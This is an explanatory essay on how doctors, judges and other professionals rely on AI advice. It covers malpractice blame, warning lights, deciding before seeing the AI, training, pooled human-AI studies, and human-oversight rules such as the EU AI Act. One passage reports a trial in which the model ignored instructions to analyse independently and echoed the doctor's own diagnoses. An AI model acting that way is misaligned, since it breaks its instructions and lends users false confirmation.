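For doctors, the most obvious source of blame is a malpractice case. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) tested a common legal argument that doctors who follow an AI's unusual advice will face more liability. They gave a representative sample of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended a standard or unusual drug dosage, the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed. According to Healthcare IT News, participants judged the decision by what most doctors, and a reasonable doctor, would do in similar circumstances.

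Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that doctors reduced their liability by accepting the AI's advice when it recommended standard care, but when it recommended something unusual, rejecting that advice and giving standard care did not protect them.

This pattern would make sense if jurors gave a doctor credit both for providing standard care and for agreeing with the AI. A doctor who accepts standard advice gets credit for both, and one who rejects it gets credit for neither. Accepting unusual advice earns credit only for agreeing with the AI, and rejecting it earns credit only for standard care. If jurors value the two about equally, the doctor gains nothing by rejecting unusual advice. The experiment did not measure the two separately, so this is only one possible explanation.

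An AI can leave a record of an abnormality that a radiologist missed. In a mock-jury experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, people were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had caught the abnormality the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. This result can make overriding the AI look worse than it is, because a radiologist who rightly dismisses 50 false alarms and wrongly dismisses one real tumour is likely to be sued only over the tumour.

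The point at which the radiologist consults the AI may also matter. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study in which mock jurors judged the liability of a radiologist whose patient had suffered irreversible brain damage. Their judgements depended on how AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow. A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the AI's can at least prove that she made one.

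Mock jurors usually read a short case description alone, whereas real jurors hear experts and lawyers and then deliberate together. Real cases also often settle before reaching a jury. But doctors respond to the liability they expect, and they may misjudge it. Health Imaging reports that Tobia and colleagues found potential jurors "surprisingly favorable" to AI in precision medicine. A doctor who still thinks following unusual advice is legally risky may reject good advice to avoid a penalty that jurors would not impose.

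Legal commentary can encourage doctors to believe that the safest way to use AI is to confirm what they already planned to do. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes an argument for this view, which is that the law protects doctors who follow standard care. A doctor who uses AI only this way gives up most of its value, because it can improve her decision only if it leads her to change it.

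### What unequal blame does to a careful professional

Suppose a doctor must either follow or override an AI, and a wrong choice harms the patient equally either way. She thinks the AI has a chance *p* of being right. If she cares only about blame, she will follow it when the blame she expects for following is smaller:

(1 − *p*) × blame for wrongly following < *p* × blame for wrongly overriding

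| Blame for wrongly following | Blame for wrongly overriding | She follows if the AI's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 75% |

If the professional is blamed equally for wrongly following the AI's advice and for wrongly overriding it, she does what is best for the patient. If wrongly overriding it brings three times as much blame, she will follow some advice that she thinks is probably wrong. For example, if the AI has a 30% chance of being right for each of 100 patients, following its advice would harm 70 of them and overriding it would harm 30. At one unit of blame for each patient harmed by following and three for each harmed by overriding, she would receive 70 units for following the advice and 90 for overriding it. She therefore follows it, and 40 more patients are harmed than if she had overridden it.

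The reverse happens when wrongly following the AI brings three times as much blame as wrongly overriding it. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right, then out of 100 patients, overriding it harms 70 and following it harms 30. She overrides it anyway, because overriding brings her 70 units of blame and following would bring 90. Lawyers may face this kind of incentive after the publicity about court filings with invented cases. An observer who saw only her decisions might think she trusted AI too much in the first situation and too little in the second, although her beliefs about the AI were accurate in both.

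Most doctors also care about their patients. If each harmed patient causes this doctor 10 units of distress on top of the blame, the 25% in the table becomes 46% (11 / 24). She would then defer against her own judgement only when she was nearly undecided. Unequal blame should therefore matter most in difficult cases, where her judgement is also most useful.

Unlike a jury's blame, disapproval from colleagues doesn't depend on whether anyone is harmed. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins gave a doctor lower ratings for using AI, even as a check. A doctor can avoid that disapproval by not opening the software, but once its recommendation is in the patient's record, a jury may blame her for rejecting it. She may therefore avoid using AI when she can, but follow its recommendation if one is already in the record.

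### Rules set by employers

Employers can turn these outside expectations into rules, but researchers have tested this route less directly than the others. In one small example, the savings bank insisted that everyone advised by a banker with AI get identical advice, because customers might be dissatisfied if they discovered that others had heard something different. A banker under such a rule can't adapt her advice to a customer, even if she knows something relevant about him.

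The bank also expected customers to want different information about the AI and the banker. The researchers told customers how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was, because the bank said customers rarely ask about a banker's accuracy. Instead, they described the banker's experience and financial interest in giving good advice. If customers had known that the two were about equally accurate, they might have had less reason to prefer the banker, although the online experiment suggests that some preference would have remained.

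Rules can also make it harder to depart from the AI's advice, but they do not necessarily lead to blind deference. Call workers in Allegheny County were more likely to override wrong scores than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

Kentucky's judges needed only to state a reason, but this requirement began at the same time as the recommendations and applied to the same defendants. Some of the 30% to 40% increase may have come from having to justify cash bail aloud rather than from the protection of a recommendation. A hospital that required doctors to explain every override might change their decisions in the same way, especially if the doctors thought a patient's lawyer would read the explanation. If the hospital required no explanation for following the AI, an unsure doctor would have one more reason to defer to it.

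## What makes people check AI advice well?

Making doctors explain every override may push some of them to accept bad advice. Remedies for over-reliance carry the opposite risk, because a doctor who becomes more suspicious of an AI will catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its right answers. A good remedy has to reduce acceptance of wrong advice but not of right advice.

Which effect matters more again depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a warning makes doctors 20 points more accurate when the AI is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. In an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, the warning raises accuracy by 7.5 points (half of 20, minus half of 5). In a clinic where 1 answer in 20 is wrong, it lowers accuracy by 3.75 points. It breaks even when the AI is wrong one time in five. (If a missed error does far more harm than a rejected right answer,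 the warning may still be worth having in the clinic.)

Remedies and other design changes do not reliably help people rely on AI advice appropriately. In the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, these changes improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

### A warning light on doubtful advice

In a 2026 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians, all trained in using language models, six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the cases.

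One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a medical benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a rating of the advice on each case. The rating, shown as a number with a red, orange or green light, was the average of three language models' judgements. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The study is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review.

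The gain is an average over all six cases, so different combinations of effects could have produced it. If the cues had no effect on the three cases with good advice, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. If they acted like the warning in the invented example, they did some harm when the advice was right, and would do more harm than good in a clinic with a reliable AI.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only make a doctor more or less cautious in general. She can use the light to decide which advice to check, but this only helps if the rating is right.

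According to the trial's registration, a red light would mean that the three models' average confidence in the advice was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. A green light would require 100% confidence from all three, and orange would cover everything in between. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90% and the models' average confidence in some advice is 85%. The light would be red, but if that confidence is accurate, such advice is right 85 times out of 100. Doctors would therefore do better to check red-lit advice again than to reject it outright, which would discard many right answers.

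The more serious problem is that a wrong answer can get a green light if the rating models make the same mistake as the adviser. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. More accurate models had more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

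In a hypothetical example, an adviser gives a doctor 100 wrong answers. Without a warning light, the doctor would accept 50 of them. With the light, she accepts 10% of the wrong answers marked red and 80% of those marked green. The rating models mark a wrong answer green only if they make the same error.

| Errors the rating models share | Wrong answers marked red | Wrong answers marked green | Wrong answers she accepts |
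|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 38 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 66 |

If the rating models share more than about 57 of the 100 errors, she would do better without the light. Adding more models won't help much if they have all learned the same mistake.

The trial may have understated this problem. The researchers planted the errors, so the rating models had no particular reason to make the same ones. When ChatGPT itself gets a case wrong, perhaps because the symptoms strongly suggest a more common disease, other models may well make the same mistake. Qazi and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the rating models, and GPT-5.1 is also the model giving the advice. A stronger test would use ChatGPT's real mistakes and report the results separately for right and wrong advice.

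### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general rule, such as "this system is usually right", which they apply to every case. An explanation can't correct this habit if people don't read it carefully.

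Buçinca and colleagues therefore tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements at the moment of decision. Doctors and pilots already use such interruptions, including checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Someone who chooses an answer before seeing the AI's will notice if the two differ, which gives her a reason to read the AI's explanation. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may never form her own, and then she would have no disagreement to alert her if the AI is wrong.

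The researchers showed photographs of meals to 199 online participants, who had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of three forcing functions: they decided first and could then revise, clicked a button if they wanted the advice, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient to remove.

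| | No AI | Immediate advice | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions reduced over-reliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. The three functions produced similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's advice works better than just having to wait for it.

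The last row suggests that forcing also lowered accuracy when the AI was right. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but overall accuracy rose by only 1. This implies that accuracy on the other meals fell by about 5 points, from roughly 72% to 67%. The estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded and adjusted, and a fall of that size could be chance. If the fall is real, these forcing functions would lower overall accuracy with any AI that was wrong less than about one time in five.

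People also found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that let its doctors choose would probably end up with a less protective design. Forcing designs also take more time. For a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day, a 30-second wait on each adds half an hour. If she has to decide before seeing the AI's advice, she does the full work even on scans where the AI could have saved her some.

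Forcing functions also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the few cases where they would probably improve the decision. That would reduce the drawbacks, but the software would have to predict which advice is doubtful, and this is also the hard part of designing a warning light.

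A milder version is to show only part of the AI's solution, so that the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People relied less on wrong answers than when they saw no explanation. But according to *AI Watchdog* (2026), showing the complete solution worked even better. Anyone can check a fully explained route by adding up the distances, which is harder when part of the explanation is hidden.

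Results from more professional tasks are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three kinds of forcing reduced the AI's biasing influence. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. They did not take longer, so the worry that deciding first wastes time may be exaggerated. But deciding first may only have moved them from relying on the AI too much towards relying on it too little.

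### Who should speak first?

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice protects a doctor's judgement from its influence, but seeing the advice first may be better if the AI's judgement is stronger than hers. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians, who each had an hour for up to six written cases.

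The doctors used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI were each meant to analyse the case independently. The system then listed where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the case with the system before settling on a final answer. The AI's analysis came first in one group, and the doctor's came first in the other.

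| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with usual resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |

The paper gives the AI's score alone as both 87% and 90%. The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who answered before the AI did, so part of their improvement could come from thinking about the case twice.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 16. This seems to contradict the case for deciding first, but the trial can't show which order would protect doctors when the AI is wrong. The AI was better than the doctors, nobody had planted errors in its advice, and being influenced by a better adviser usually helps.

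Some advice seemed to do harm. Among the doctors who answered before the AI did, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell after the AI's analysis in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

The AI's analysis can also be less independent when the doctor gives her diagnoses first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. The model didn't always follow its instructions to ignore the doctor's answer. A doctor who sees her own diagnoses repeated may take this as confirmation, even though the AI partly copied them from her.

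Software could avoid both problems by sending the model the case without the doctor's notes and hiding its answer until she has recorded her own. She would still have to spend time on a first answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to about 90 seconds.

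The trial reused the cases from the 2024 study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in which an ordinary chatbot hadn't clearly helped doctors. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new design. Doctors also pasted the whole case into the system, which may have mattered just as much because nobody missed good advice by asking a poor question. The doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a chatbot or similar tool, compared with 32% in the earlier study.

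Unlike the forcing functions, this way of working was popular. At least 95% of the doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, though people who volunteer for such a trial probably already like AI.

### Training

Training is probably the easiest remedy for an employer to adopt, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice misled even trained physicians, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot course in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then practised diagnosis with a chatbot. It notes that evidence on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

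A proper test of a course on checking AI advice would randomly assign only some doctors to take it, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice. If the trained doctors rejected more of both kinds, the course would have taught them only to be suspicious. Most courses can easily teach that language models make things up, but it is harder to teach which cases a particular model gets wrong, and that lesson may be out of date when the hospital buys a new version.

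Knowing about a bias also doesn't prevent it. Skitka's volunteers knew the automated aid could fail, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which interrupting doctors at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about their biases beforehand. A course could still help doctors use such interruptions well, for example by teaching them that a red light means "look again".

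### Does adding a human make decisions better?

Many organisations and laws rely on a simpler remedy, requiring a person to approve the AI's decision. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested the assumption behind this by pooling 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together.

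People working with AI did better on average than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.39. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations.

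Two of the experiments show the difference. In one, people alone sorted bird images with 81% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 90%. In the other, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who is nearly guessing about hotel reviews has no sound basis for overruling the AI.

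As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and on those tasks a typical human check would make the average decision worse. The human-AI combinations performed worse mainly in decision tasks, such as classification and forecasting, where laws most often require human approval. They tended to perform better in creative tasks, such as producing text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

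The comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The average also includes older AI systems and many volunteers with little skill at the task. In Everett's more recent trial with a language model, physicians similarly did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. In the loan-officer experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, people and the algorithm did better together than either did alone, so this is possible even with a very accurate model.

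Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose an AI makes 20 small errors and one fatal one in 1,000 medical cases. If a reviewer catches the fatal error but introduces 10 new small ones, the total rises from 21 errors to 30, but patients are safer. An organisation that requires a check to catch rare, serious errors should find out whether its reviewers catch them, because these errors are especially easy to miss after a long run of good advice.

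### What oversight rules can and can't do

Ben Green, who had worked on the experiments with risk scores and online workers, used such findings to argue against much of current policy. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions that a machine makes alone, some require that staff be able to override the machine, and others require staff to understand it well enough to oversee it meaningfully.

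Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They follow wrong advice, override right advice and can't judge how accurate the system is. If so, the policies fail to protect the public and also give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because governments can answer objections by promising a human check. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official who approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

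Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works in practice. The public would then get a say before the agency could go ahead.

The argument is strongest where reviewers have little time and only the information that the algorithm used, and weaker where they have other information. Call workers in Allegheny County were more likely to override scores when a fault had made them wrong. If a government had removed these workers because of studies on volunteers, it would have lost a safeguard. Green's proposal allows for this case, because the county could have presented its evidence.

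A different reply is that human review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who has lost her benefits may want to explain her circumstances to a person who can change the decision, and she may want somebody to be answerable for it. A more accurate algorithm wouldn't satisfy either wish, and a society could reasonably accept a few more errors to satisfy both.

But approving every decision may be a poor way to serve these purposes. Suppose an official spends one minute approving each of an agency's 10,000 decisions. That takes about 167 hours and leaves her no time to listen to anyone. If 500 people appealed instead, she could give each of them 20 minutes in the same time. But appeals miss people who don't know they can appeal or are too ill or frightened to do so, and nobody appeals against a benefit they received by mistake. It is fair to hold an official responsible for a decision only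 if she had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses some of these concerns for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in credit scoring, public benefits, courts and medical diagnosis. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

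The duty to give overseers real authority addresses part of Green's complaint. The duty to make them aware of automation bias looks weaker, because awareness alone seems to offer limited protection. Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite error, which is rejecting good AI advice. A bank could train its staff to be wary of the AI and let them override it, and they might then refuse sound borrowers whom the AI had accepted. The article doesn't require the bank to measure how often its staff make either error.

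These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and courts, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

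A hospital or bank can test whether its human check works without waiting for the law to require it. It could give its reviewers old cases with known outcomes, some with right advice and some with wrong, and count how often they accept the wrong advice or reject the right advice. The wrong advice should come from mistakes its own AI has made, since invented ones may be easier to spot.
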